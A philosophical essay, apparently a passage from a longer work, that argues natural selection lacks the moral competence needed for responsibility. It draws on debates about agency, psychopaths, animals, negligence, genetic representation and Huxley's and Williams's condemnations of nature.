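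Dennett wrote that we could describe evolution without words such as "choose" and "recognise", but that the description would be cumbersome and would miss real patterns. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, agrees that biologists would miss most of the important patterns if they gave up function and purpose, but she sees no need to attribute beliefs and reasoning to natural selection as well. Doing so would mean repeating the same formula for every organ: Nature wanted this creature to see, and believed that these materials would enable it to see, so she used them. Millikan finds nothing in selection that even resembles an inference.

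Millikan and Dennett disagree about which stance is more basic. Dennett holds that we read purposes into nature by treating it as if it were a rational designer, and that where two readings work equally well, there is no fact about which is right. Millikan holds instead that facts about what helped ancestors survive and reproduce fix most of nature's purposes, and that a creature counts as rational only because selection, or something selection produced, designed it to be. Some cases can still be unclear, such as the peacock's tail, which is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, but these are local and do not make every purpose a matter of interpretation.

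On Millikan's view, natural selection has purposes in quite a robust sense, but she says no one supposes that nature represents them. Having a purpose that nothing represents does not make natural selection an agent, just as having the purpose of pumping blood does not make a heart one.

### Evolution as a form of learning

Some biologists have argued that evolution learns. If they are right, von Bülow and Millikan may have underrated evolution, since learning from experience is something minds do.

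The mathematics gives them a good start. Let $p_i$ be the share of a population that belongs to variant $i$, let $w_i$ be that variant's fitness, and let $\bar{w}$ be the average fitness. The variant's share in the next generation is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise the probability of a hypothesis $h_i$ when we get evidence $e$, has the same form:

$$P(h_i \mid e) = \frac{P(h_i)\,P(e \mid h_i)}{P(e)}$$

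A variant's share of the population corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness corresponds to how strongly the hypothesis predicted the evidence. The birds that made three feeding trips an hour were 1.5 times as fit as those that made one, and they went from 50 to 60 per cent of the population. A statistician who gave two hypotheses even odds, and then saw evidence that was 1.5 times as likely under one of them, would also give that hypothesis a probability of 60 per cent.

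Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, take the comparison further. Evolution changes how organisms develop as well as which traits they have, because genes regulate one another. If wolves do well only when their front and hind legs are about the same length, selection will favour links between the genes for each, so that a later mutation tends to lengthen all four legs together. In computer models, such links form much as connections strengthen between brain cells that are active at the same time. The simulated populations come to produce variants like those that succeeded in the past. Some also produce new combinations suited to conditions they have never met, if those conditions have something in common with earlier ones.

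Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, try to derive natural selection from learning. They model evolving systems as neural networks in which some variables change quickly, like the state of an organism, and others change slowly, like its genes. The slow variables adjust in a way that reduces a "loss function", a measure of how badly the system is doing. In their model, replication and selection are features of this learning, which happens at many levels and began before life. Frank's equation, which covers both natural selection and the training of AI systems, belongs to the same line of work.

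A system can learn in this sense without being an agent. It needs only feedback that leaves lasting changes, so that it later does better on some measure, as a spam filter does. If every such learner were an agent, the theory of Vanchurin and colleagues would imply that there were agents among the molecules that preceded life.

The comparison also raises the question of what does the learning. Von Bülow points out that conditioning in animals is a kind of selection, since rewards make some behaviours more frequent and punishments make others rarer. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, the rat is the agent and conditioning is a process within it. By the same reasoning, the population would be the learner, and natural selection would be the process by which it learns.

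A population stores something like information about its past, and that information can be misleading. Young sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. For millions of years that was the sea, but now it is sometimes a lit building such as a hotel. This is the closest thing evolution has to a false belief. But it is individual turtles that act on the information, and the population does not use it to decide what to do, because its members compete with one another and do not act as a group.

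### Companies

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet no court convicted anyone. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who discuss the case in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that a company can be responsible in its own right, in addition to the people who work for it. They give three conditions:

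1. The group faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence that it needs to judge the options.
3. It has the control that it needs to choose between them.

These conditions require neither a human body nor conscious experience. *Legislative Intent and Agency* describes a view on which a mental state is whatever stands in the right relations to other mental states and to behaviour. A company can have intentions and beliefs in this sense. If it intends to open a factory, it will look for a site, expect to be able to pay for it, and give up the plan if it cannot.

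List and Pettit use voting paradoxes to show that a company's judgements can't always be just those of its directors. Suppose three directors agree to put a guard on a machine if the machine is dangerous and the guard would work.

| | Is the machine dangerous? | Would the guard work? | Should we fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
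| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority judgements are inconsistent, so to act sensibly the company needs a procedure that makes its judgements consistent. If it votes on the two factual questions and draws the conclusion from the answers, the company itself will judge that it should install the guard, although two of its three directors are against doing so.

Natural selection does not meet the first condition. Its outcomes can matter morally, since a good deal may depend on whether a population comes to contain partial or impartial mothers. But a choice requires options that something can consider, and partiality can spread without anything deciding between the two possible populations. The board with the unguarded machine, by contrast, can consider both courses of action.

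Natural selection does not meet the second condition either. A company can form judgements, since it can commission a safety report, misread it and correct itself. Natural selection forms no judgements about anything, as von Bülow and Millikan argue, so it cannot judge what is right or wrong.

Control is less straightforward. List and Pettit ask how a company can control what happens when its employees always perform the acts. They give the analogy of water boiling in a sealed flask. One molecule cracks the glass, but the temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. A company can likewise arrange for the bow doors to be closed whoever is on duty. Natural selection has something like this control. If one mutation for better eyesight had not arisen, another might well have, and selection would have spread that one instead.

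List and Pettit's condition requires control over which option to take. A company has this control when its arrangements depend on its judgements, so that it would arrange things differently if it judged differently. Natural selection, like boiling water that cracks a flask, lacks this control because it has no judgements for its results to depend on. *Natural selection according to Darwin* would deny it even the causal role that the water's temperature plays in cracking the flask, since it reads Darwin as presenting natural selection as an effect of what organisms do, not as a cause.

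Many people would blame only a company's managers, not the company itself. This makes no difference to natural selection, which has no managers. Like a company, a population undergoing selection may include creatures with minds, such as peahens that choose their mates. In a passage that Millikan quotes, Dennett suggests that we could confirm a charge of bad motives against IBM or the CIA by finding a suitable pattern in the beliefs and intentions of the people whose joint activity makes up its actions. Natural selection is closer to a market than to a company in this respect, because although the peahens' choices add up to longer tails, no peahen intends to lengthen the tails of the species, and the peahens have no procedure for deciding anything together.

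### Harm without blame

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require much less of an agent. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it responds. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. An agent is a *moral* agent if it can do moral good or harm, even if it has no mental states. They call this approach "mindless morality", and their examples include search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives without knowing that they are doing good.

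An evolving population comes close to this standard. It changes when the climate does, mutation changes it even when its surroundings stay the same, and the links between genes that Watson and Szathmáry describe affect how it responds to later changes. If we describe natural selection at the level of whole populations, Floridi and Sanders may have to count it as an agent, and one that does harm whenever it spreads a cruel trait.

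Floridi and Sanders would not have to blame natural selection, because they distinguish accountability, which means being the source of a moral harm, from responsibility, which also requires intentions and other mental states. (Shoemaker uses "accountability" for who may fairly be blamed, which is closer to what Floridi and Sanders call responsibility.) Their artificial agents can be corrected, and they suggest modifying, disconnecting or deleting a harmful program.

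We already correct natural selection without blaming it. Doctors give patients with tuberculosis several drugs at once because one drug can kill bacteria that are resistant to another, which makes resistance less likely to spread. They are correcting a harmful process, and they would have no more reason to do so if the process were also at fault. Calling it an agent would add little too, since engineers can dam a river without calling it an agent.

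The nurse at the clinic could see patients strictly in order of how ill they are, regardless of who pleads for them. This would protect the sicker child from a preference that natural selection helped to produce, and the clinic could adopt the rule without blaming natural selection or even the mother.

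## Moral competence: representing moral considerations and responding to them

The main argument for clearing natural selection of blame does not depend on whether it counts as an agent. It should therefore also persuade people who define agency loosely enough to include evolving populations, as Floridi and Sanders may have to. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Something is morally responsible only if it has moral competence, the capacity to recognise moral considerations and to let them guide what it does.
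2. Moral competence requires representing moral considerations.
3. Natural selection represents no moral considerations.
4. So natural selection is not morally responsible for anything, including the goals it produces.

A moral consideration is a fact that counts morally for or against doing something, such as the fact that it will hurt someone. The mother at the clinic represents one if she sees that the other child is sicker than her son, even if she goes ahead anyway. The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. All three have critics, and the first two need amending.

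### Psychopaths

People usually accept the first premise because blame would be unfair without moral competence. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, whose father is a sadistic dictator and raises him to be another. JoJo tortures people and is happy to be someone who does. Wolf thinks it may still be unfair to blame him, because he cannot see that he is doing wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, JoJo's upbringing matters only because it left him in this state. Anyone else who could not help having bad values would have the same excuse.

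Psychopaths are a harder case, since many people regard them as models of wickedness. Philosophers usually discuss an idealised psychopath, who reasons well in general but cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. Talbert (2021) describes three views of such a person in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*. Dana Nelkin thinks the psychopath is not cruel, because cruelty takes some grasp of what one is disregarding. Gary Watson thinks the psychopath is cruel but that we cannot sensibly hold him to moral demands he cannot understand. Talbert, like T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, thinks the psychopath is cruel and that his victims may fairly resent him.

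Watson invented a creature called Psychlops to show that making judgements about reasons is not enough for malice. Psychlops can judge that something's flavour counts in favour of eating it, and that whatever leads to a tasty meal is worth doing, but it can only make judgements that derive from these. If it eats you, it has in a sense judged that your death does not matter, but Watson calls it ferocious rather than malicious. Nelkin doubts that a psychopath can show any more ill will than Psychlops can. Watson and Talbert reply that psychopaths live among us as colleagues and relatives, weigh many kinds of reasons, and can set themselves against what other people want.

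Talbert then compares two people who each injure you to get something they want. Both know they will hurt you, and neither stops to ask whether this is justified. One of them could have asked and might then have seen that it was wrong. The other is a psychopath, so he couldn't have. Talbert does not see why an ability the first person never used should make only that person a fair target for resentment.

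Nelkin argues that a psychopath who happens to enjoy seeing other people have a good time is not kind, because he does nothing for their sake, and that by the same reasoning the ordinary psychopath is not cruel. Talbert revises the example so that the man likes helping people in ways that make them happy for years. We might not call him kind, but something like gratitude would be appropriate, and so something like resentment may be appropriate towards the psychopath who harms us.

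Talbert may be right, and if he is, the first premise is false. But his objection relies on the fact that psychopaths, like ordinary wrongdoers, deliberate, foresee the injury and judge that it is no reason to stop. Natural selection does none of this. It doesn't even make judgements about food, as Psychlops does. Talbert's objection therefore calls for a weaker first premise, that responsibility requires either moral competence or a broad capacity to judge what counts as a reason for acting, and natural selection has neither.

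### Children and other animals

Children in a playground are agents, but most adults would hesitate to hold the youngest morally responsible for biting or shoving. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, compares these children with dogs at a park. We may reprimand either for fighting, but children will normally become moral agents, and that partly shapes how we treat them. This fits the first premise well. We expect more of children as they understand more, and scolding a child who only half understands can help her understand the rest.

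Philosophers disagree more about animals. Ruse (1988), in *Response to Williams*, holds that morality requires a conscious being that makes judgements and intends some consequences rather than others. He says that if a rattlesnake strikes blindly, its strike is morally no different from a bolt of lightning. But he thinks chimpanzees probably are thinking, acting beings of the required kind.

Borchert and Dewey's *In Praise of Animals* goes further. It describes Scarlett, a cat who went into a burning building to save her five kittens. By the time they were all out, her eyelids were burned and she could not open her eyes, but she kept checking that they were safe. On the theory Borchert and Dewey favour, someone deserves praise for a right action if they did it for the reasons that make it right. Rescuing the kittens was right because they would otherwise have suffered and died, and that also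 seems to be why Scarlett did it, so she deserves some praise.

Nomy Arpaly, who holds a theory of this kind, does not extend it to animals. In a passage that Borchert and Dewey quote, she says that a dog's mind cannot grasp things like respect for persons, and that calling a dog vicious would be like calling it a philistine for failing to appreciate Mahler. Borchert and Dewey reply that a cat can at least register pain, and that pain is often what makes an action right or wrong. On their view, having fewer moral concepts limits what an animal can be responsible for but does not rule out responsibility.

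Mark Rowlands takes a middle position on animals such as a dog in Chile that weaved through highway traffic to drag an injured dog to safety. He thinks such an animal can act for moral reasons, since its distress at another's distress is a response to something bad. But he does not count it as responsible, because it does not understand what it is doing or how to evaluate the consequences. Delon sees a dilemma in this position. If people can earn praise by acting for moral reasons without reflection, it is hard to explain why dogs cannot. If responsibility does require reflection, it becomes less clear that dogs act for moral reasons in any strong sense.

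Blaming animals seems odder than praising them. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills his predecessor's cubs. Borchert and Dewey think a negative attitude to the killing may be fitting. But they add that it is often unclear whether a wild animal has done wrong, since a wolf that spared every fawn might starve.

These disputes are about how much competence is enough. Even Borchert and Dewey, who require very little, think another creature's pain must help explain why the animal acts. They would not praise Scarlett if she had run into the building after a mouse and the kittens had followed her out.

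### Huckleberry Finn and acting well without thinking it right

The second premise is that moral competence requires representing moral considerations. This could mean that a competent agent must think of some actions as right and others as wrong. The best-known counterexample is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps a man called Jim escape from slavery.

Huck believes, like everyone around him, that helping a slave to escape is stealing from the owner. He looks for an excuse to let Jim go, fails to find one and decides to turn him in. When he gets the chance, he cannot do it. He concludes that he is weak and may as well give up on morality and remain a bad boy.

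Arpaly explains in *Moral Worth* that whether Huck deserves praise depends on why he couldn't betray Jim. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett reads Huck as a soft-hearted racist boy, too squeamish to see a man in chains. If so, Huck did the right thing by accident. On the reading Arpaly prefers, Huck sees during their weeks on the raft that Jim talks as he does, knows much the same things and has the same superstitions. Without thinking it over, he comes to perceive Jim as a person like himself, and at one point he is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim. On this reading, Huck can't betray Jim because Jim is a person, which is also what makes betraying him wrong, so Huck acts for the right reason without knowing that it is the right reason.

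Arpaly also describes the opposite case. Ron is an extremist who thinks that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. He thinks about right and wrong and reaches the right answer, but he deserves no credit, because Tamara's being Jewish is not what makes killing her wrong.

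If Arpaly is right, the second premise must not require anyone to represent moral considerations *as* moral. An agent need only represent the morally relevant facts, such as that Jim is a person or that the kittens are in danger. This makes the second premise easier to accept but the third harder to defend. Natural selection plainly has no concept of wrongness, but it is less obvious that nothing in the process represents pain or need.

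### Forgetting and negligence

A father sets out to drive his baby to a child-care centre on his way to work. She has only just started there, he has never taken her on this route before, and she sleeps silently in the back. He thinks about the lecture he is going to give, drives straight to the university as usual, and leaves her in the car on a very hot day.

Children die in this way every year, and their parents are usually loving and attentive. Clarke, in *Accounting for Failure*, argues that the father is nevertheless to blame. In Clarke's view, he has done his daughter a terrible wrong, he will rightly feel guilty, and others can forgive him for what he did. Clarke says the same of Ann, a driver who misses a stop sign on an unfamiliar road while thinking about a problem at work and kills someone.

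The father represented nothing about his daughter's danger at the time. If moral competence required him to represent it then, he would have lacked competence, and nobody could blame him. The same would be true of anyone whose offence was a failure to think. Clarke's own explanation is that the father had the capacity to remember. People normally rely on their memory, attention and judgement without checking them first, and they take credit when these work. Clarke holds that they must also take responsibility when these fail, unless something such as stress or a drug had weakened the capacity. The father's forgetting shows that he meant no harm, but Clarke does not think it excuses him.

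Critics reply that a lapse of memory is just a glitch, like a careful person dropping a vase, which is a failure but not a blameworthy one. Clarke agrees about the vase but thinks the father's case is different because the father failed to carry out his own intention, which is a failure of rationality and not just a malfunction. The distinction is not very sharp, since the father had no more control over whether he thought of his daughter than a careful person has over a slip of the fingers.

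Clarke cites three studies by Murray and colleagues that count against the idea that we blame the father only because we wrongly suspect him of not caring enough. The researchers told people about someone who forgot to do what he had promised, and varied how much he cared about keeping the promise. Even when he cared a great deal, the average ratings of fault and blame were generally well above the middle of a seven-point scale. So people can blame someone without imagining ill will, although they could still be wrong to blame him.

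Neil Levy thinks it is a mistake to blame people who merely forget. He argues that natural selection gave us a disposition to blame because blame marked out people who were likely to cheat. Someone who forgets is not one of them, so blaming him misapplies the disposition. Clarke replies that what a disposition evolved to do has no moral bearing on how we should use it. We do not think celibacy is immoral, for example, just because it defeats the purpose for which sexual desire evolved.

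The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* counts whether blame requires awareness of wrongdoing as one of the two most significant debates in its area, and the argument about natural selection should not depend on the answer. To leave room for Clarke's view, the second premise must be that moral competence requires the *capacity* to represent moral considerations. The third premise must then be that natural selection lacks this capacity, which is a stronger claim than that it has never represented any. The father could have remembered what he overlooked, but natural selection could never have taken into account the victims of a harmful disposition that spreads through a population.

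### Information in genomes

Biologists often say that genomes carry information about the environments past generations lived in, which raises a challenge to the third premise. If that information counts as representation, and selection put it there, then perhaps selection can represent things.

In one sense, information is only correlation, as when smoke carries information about fire. One fact carries information about another if it makes the other more probable. Suppose that half of all hares live in valleys with snowy winters, and that a gene for a white winter coat is carried by 90 per cent of the hares there and 10 per cent of the hares elsewhere. If you find the gene in a hare, the probability that it comes from a snowy valley rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The standard measure of this is mutual information,

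$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is how uncertain we are about $X$ to begin with, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is how uncertain we remain on average once we know $Y$. We start with 1 bit of uncertainty about the snow and have about 0.47 bits left after looking at the gene, so the gene carries about 0.53 bits of information.

The measure is symmetrical, so the snow carries as much information about the gene as the gene carries about the snow, yet nobody thinks that snow represents genes. In *The transmission sense of information*, Bergstrom and Rosvall (2008) therefore propose a more demanding sense, in which an object conveys information if its function is to reduce the uncertainty of an agent who observes it, and it does this through the order of its parts. They compare inheritance to posting a friend a compact disc. The genome is the disc, and it gives the offspring information about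 how to make a living in the world.

Shea (2013), in *Inherited Representations are Read in Development*, argues that genes represent things much as a honeybee's dance does. For example, when a returning bee waggles three times vertically, the watching bees fly 250 metres towards the sun. The dance represents nectar at that spot for three reasons. Dances of this type tend to occur when there is nectar there, this correlation helps explain why bees evolved to dance, and the bees that follow the dance succeed because the nectar is there.

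Shea finds the same pattern in genes. The gene for white coats spread because white hares were hard to see against snow. The gene now correlates with snow, and a hare that grows a white coat does well if snow still falls. So the gene represents that winters are snowy. Like other representations, it can be wrong, as it would be if winters warmed and white hares stood out against bare ground.

*Are Genetic Representations Read in Development?* (2016) describes the question of whether genes have this kind of meaning as still very much in dispute. But suppose Shea is right that they do. In his model, a whole episode of natural selection produces the representation, but only the developing organisms use it, to grow the traits it was selected for. A printing press can produce a pamphlet against cruelty without being able to take cruelty into account. Similarly, natural selection can produce a representation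 in a genome without being able to take into account what it represents. Bergstrom and Rosvall's definition supports the same conclusion, because the genome reduces the offspring's uncertainty.

Genes may still represent something of moral importance, since Huck did not need the concept of wrongness to do so. On Shea's account, a gene that makes parents answer a baby's cries might represent that crying babies are usually in need, and a baby's need is a moral consideration. So the third premise has to rest on the point that selection produces such representations without using them, rather than on the claim that no genome represents anything morally relevant.

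On this account, what genes represent also depends entirely on what helped their carriers to reproduce. Biologists usually explain why male lions kill cubs by pointing out that a lioness becomes fertile again sooner after losing her young. A gene behind this behaviour would represent something about the fertility of lionesses but nothing about the pain of the cubs, because that pain did not help the males to have more offspring.

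### Responding to reasons without representing them

Perhaps the second premise should not mention representation. We want people to respond to moral considerations, and a process might do that without representing anything.

Fischer and Ravizza, who base control on responsiveness to reasons, divide this responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains how they decided how much of each to require. If responsible people always had to respond to a sufficient reason, nobody who gave in to temptation would be responsible. But it is not enough that someone would respond in at least one possible situation. A shoplifter who would put a coat back only if its price ended in a seven would meet that condition, but his pattern of responses is too strange for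 him to count as responsible.

So Fischer and Ravizza require only weak reactivity but a stronger, more regular receptivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pattern of receptivity must make sense to an observer, so that someone who accepts one reason as sufficient would also accept a stronger one. It must also include a range of moral considerations. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that psychopathy suggests receptivity has at least two subsystems. If so, someone might respond regularly to some kinds of reasons but not to others, and regularity alone would not ensure receptivity to moral reasons.

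Natural selection seems to do rather well by this standard. There are often good reasons for the traits it spreads, even if nobody has those reasons, as Dennett says of free-floating rationales. We can see what selection responds to in the earlier equation that resembles Bayes' rule, where a variant's new frequency is its old frequency multiplied by its fitness and divided by the mean fitness.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a species inherit a disposition to kill rivals' infants, that these killers have a fitness of 1.1 and all others have a fitness of 1.0, and that offspring always have the same disposition as their parents. Mean fitness is then 0.10 × 1.1 + 0.90 × 1.0 = 1.01, and the killers' frequency in the next generation is 0.10 × 1.1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.109. If the fitnesses stayed the same, the killers would make up about half of the population after 23 generations. If the killers' fitness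 were 0.9 instead, mean fitness would be 0.99 and their frequency would fall to about 0.091 after one generation.

Nothing in this calculation mentions the infants. We can vary how much they suffer and see what difference it makes:

| | Killers' fitness is 1.1 | Killers' fitness is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The infants die instantly | rises to 0.109 | falls to 0.091 |
| The infants die slowly and in pain | rises to 0.109 | falls to 0.091 |

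The suffering could make a difference by changing fitness. If infants in pain cried out, for example, and their cries attracted predators that also ate the killers, the killers' fitness might drop from 1.1 to 0.9. Let $p$ be the killers' frequency and $p'$ their frequency in the next generation, let $w$ be their fitness and $\bar{w}$ the mean, and let $m$ be the amount of suffering. If everyone else's fitness stays at 1, the effect of a little more suffering is

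$$\frac{dp'}{dm} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\bar{w}^2} \times \frac{dw}{dm}$$

The last term is the effect of suffering on the killers' fitness. If this term is zero, the whole effect is zero, however great the suffering. Otherwise, the suffering matters only as a cause of something else, so a loud noise that hurt nobody but drew the same predators would reduce the killing just as much.

People also respond to moral facts indirectly, so it may seem unfair to hold this against natural selection. Huck has no direct access to Jim's being a person and has to go by what Jim says and does. But these cues give Huck an idea of Jim that outlasts any one of them, so he would still treat Jim as a person if Jim lost his voice. Selection depends only on fitness, and once fitness is fixed, nothing about the infants can alter the result.

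In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, natural selection has a regular pattern of response. If an advantage of 0.1 is enough for a disposition to spread, so is an advantage of 0.2, and in this respect selection is more consistent than most people. But selection doesn't respond to moral considerations, so it fails their test even if we don't require it to represent anything. A defender of the main argument therefore doesn't have to claim that competence requires representation.

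### Whether selection could track moral truth

Moral facts may often affect fitness. Parents who neglect their young leave fewer descendants, and people who betray their friends may get no help from anyone. Someone might therefore suggest that the results of selection follow the moral truth over the long run, even though each step depends on fitness alone.

Street's "Darwinian dilemma" challenges this idea. She aims it at moral realists, who hold that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. Realists must say either that the selective forces that shaped our values are related to these moral truths or that they are not. If they are not, our values could be correct only by a remarkable coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat.

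If the realist says there is a relation, the obvious proposal is that perceiving moral truths helped our ancestors, much as seeing predators did. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that people who felt they should look after their children did so, and therefore had more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. Ruse similarly thinks that believing in right and wrong made our ancestors fitter by making them social, and that the belief did not need to correspond to any moral reality "out there".

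Some realists reply with a third-factor explanation, in which two things go together because a third thing links them, without either causing the other. David Enoch proposes that survival and reproductive success are at least somewhat good. Selection has pushed us towards valuing whatever promotes them, so many of the things we value are good. Our values then match the moral truth fairly well, although no one had to perceive that truth and it did not influence selection.

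The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a moral claim, that survival is good, which selection would have led us to believe anyway. Defenders answer that we also couldn't show our eyesight to be reliable without relying on it at some point. Enoch himself accepts that some luck remains, since selection might have pushed creatures towards something worthless. The infanticide example also suggests that the match between what selection favours and what is good is rough at best. A disposition to kill infants spreads whenever it raises the killer's fitness enough, and the survival of the killer's offspring does not make the killing good.

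For the question of responsibility, though, we can grant the realist a perfect match. Kant described a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for profits. He does the right thing but earns no moral credit. Arpaly argues that he would earn none even if an invisible hand ensured that the profit motive reliably led to right actions, because he is not moved by fairness to his customers. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a very good novel.

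Selection that reliably favoured the good would be like the grocer. Cruel dispositions would die out because cruel creatures left fewer offspring, but if those creatures began to leave more, the same process would spread cruelty. The process would not be morally responsible for the creatures' good fortune. It would have less claim to responsibility than the grocer, because he could think about his customers if he tried, so we can blame him if he cheats them.

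Even if the tracking proposal is right and our ancestors did perceive moral truths, that would not make natural selection morally competent. The ancestors would have been morally competent, and selection would have favoured them because they had more children. Selection also favoured animals with good eyesight, though it cannot see.

### The argument as amended

The objections to the original premises leave a longer argument, but one that asks people to accept less:

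1. Something is morally responsible only if it has the capacity to respond to moral considerations or, failing that, a broad capacity to judge what counts as a reason for acting.
2. Natural selection makes no judgements, so it lacks the second capacity.
3. The facts that matter morally affect the results of selection only through fitness, and selection has no means of noticing or correcting the cases in which what is fitter is worse. So it lacks the first capacity too.
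4. So natural selection is not morally responsible for the goals it produces.

Talbert could accept the first premise, since it is compatible with resenting psychopaths. It is also compatible with Huck deserving praise, the forgetful father deserving blame, and Shea's view of genes. The third premise now matters most, and it is a claim about how selection works, not about what responsibility is. Refuting it would require a case in which suffering changed what selection favoured while every variant's fitness stayed the same. The equation rules that out because it makes selection depend only on fitness.

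Anyone who still holds natural selection responsible has to reject the first premise and say that something could deserve blame even if it can neither respond to moral considerations nor judge anything to be a reason. They would then find it hard to explain why lightning does not deserve blame for damaging the barn.

The argument also applies to blind processes outside biology. Any such process optimises some measure, and if morally relevant facts affect its results only through that measure, it is no more responsible than natural selection is. The argument covers good results as well as bad ones. If the mother's love for her son is good, selection deserves no more credit for it than it deserves blame for the lion that kills another male's cubs.

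## Condemning, resenting and thanking nature

Many people condemn nature even though they know it has no mind. They call it cruel or immoral, and the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley found it guilty. If the argument about moral competence is sound, these people are either making a mistake or not blaming nature. Mostly they are judging it to be very bad, which one can do without holding anyone responsible. But it is harder to accuse nature of injustice, or to feel resentment or gratitude towards it, without believing that someone was responsible.

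### From Hume to Huxley

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Philo pictures a blind nature pouring out "maimed and abortive children" without any parental care. He also repeats an argument about God, quoted in *Theodicy and End-of-Life Care*, that Hume credits to the Greek philosopher Epicurus. If God wants to prevent evil but cannot, he is not all-powerful. If he can but does not want to, he is malevolent. If he can and wants to, why is there any evil? Philo thinks the cause of the universe is most probably neither good nor malicious, and cares no more about good and ill than about heat and cold.

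John Stuart Mill's essay *Nature*, published in 1874 after his death, argues against the advice to "follow nature", though it reads like an indictment of nature itself. Mill writes that every day nature does nearly everything for which people hang or imprison one another, including burning, starving and poisoning. He argues that if nature is everything that happens, we cannot help following it. If it is whatever happens without human interference, the advice is terrible, because anyone who took it and did to others what storms and famines do would be a monster and would bear the guilt.

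In *Just Because It's Natural Doesn't Mean It's Good* (Nautilus, 2020), the biologist David Barash quotes a letter in which Darwin complained of the "clumsy, wasteful, blundering low and horridly cruel works of nature". A few years later, Darwin wrote to the botanist Asa Gray that he could not persuade himself that a kind and all-powerful God had designed wasps whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. The wasps are evidence against such a God because designing them would be a dreadful thing to do. If nobody designed the wasps, the caterpillars are no better off, but nobody has wronged them.

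Huxley came closer to accusing nature. In "Evolution and Ethics", his 1893 Oxford lecture, he imagined bringing the cosmos before "the tribunal of ethics". He said that the human conscience revolted against nature's moral indifference, and that humanity, the "microscopic atom", should have found the "illimitable macrocosm" guilty.

Goslee's *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation* (2004) quotes at length from an earlier essay by Huxley that suggests a milder reading. Huxley imagines a spectator with a perfect intellect who cannot feel pain. The universe would look to this spectator like a kaleidoscope, always forming beautiful new patterns, and would look no less beautiful because creatures were caught between the bits of glass. Huxley says that disorder is only our name for the part of the order that gives us pain. On this reading, someone who condemns nature is describing how it looks to creatures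 that can suffer, and need not find any fault in the order itself.

The lecture's practical advice does not depend on nature being guilty either. Huxley held that society's ethical progress depends on combating the "cosmic process", by which he meant evolution and the struggle for existence. A reviewer in *The Athenæum* asked whether the ethical process that combats the cosmic process is not itself part of it. Huxley had compared the ethical process to the governor of a steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast. An engine may need a governor even though it does nothing wrong by speeding up.

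### Immorality without anyone to blame

The biologist George Williams thought that Huxley had judged nature too mildly. In 1988 *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, published Williams's essay on Huxley's lecture, with four comments and his reply. Williams agrees that it is odd to find nature guilty if it is merely indifferent, but he would rather change the description of nature than withdraw the judgement of guilt. He thinks that "moral indifference" may describe the physical universe, but that natural selection maximises short-sighted selfishness and deserves the stronger term "gross immorality".

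Much of Williams's essay is evidence for this. In one colony of ground squirrels, other ground squirrels killed about 8 per cent of the young. In a colony of prairie dogs, infanticide occurred in nearly half the litters. One observer of black eagles recorded a larger chick attacking its smaller nest mate hundreds of times over three days, until the smaller one died. Male langur monkeys that take over a group try to kill the unweaned infants, for the same reason that male lions kill cubs. Williams points out that if killing infants raises a male's fitness even slightly, a mother who loses her infant this way still gains genetically from having a son who will later kill other mothers' infants.

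Williams also compares how often animals and people kill their own kind. Biologists who watch any wild population for a thousand hours tend to record a death from fighting between neighbours. In Houston, then apparently the most murderous big city in America, someone would have to watch ten residents for three centuries to have a good chance of seeing one murder. Williams does not say how many animals the biologists were watching, but the number would have to be enormous for the two rates to be equal. Watching a hundred animals for a thousand hours covers about 11 years of animal life, compared with 3,000 years of human life in the Houston example.

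Williams uses "immoral" as pacifists do when they call war immoral. Pacifists can accept that wars have complex causes and seldom start because somebody consciously decides to do evil. They call war immoral because it systematically produces results they find repugnant. Williams does not say that anyone is to blame, and he says that his use of the word likewise need not imply "any intentional evil or personal accountability".

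The comparison with war is only partly helpful. A pacifist who calls war immoral usually also thinks that governments should not wage it and that soldiers should refuse to fight. Nobody wages natural selection or could have refused to start it. Without those implications, calling it "grossly immoral" means something like calling it "systematically very bad", which is still a serious claim.

### The rattlesnake

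Williams thinks a rattlesnake's strike differs morally from a bolt of lightning because a snake's fangs are weapons. Ruse sees no moral difference if the snake strikes blindly, and answers that "weapon" and "design" are metaphors here. He adds that if harm done without understanding were a moral matter, the law would have no reason to accept mental incompetence as a defence.

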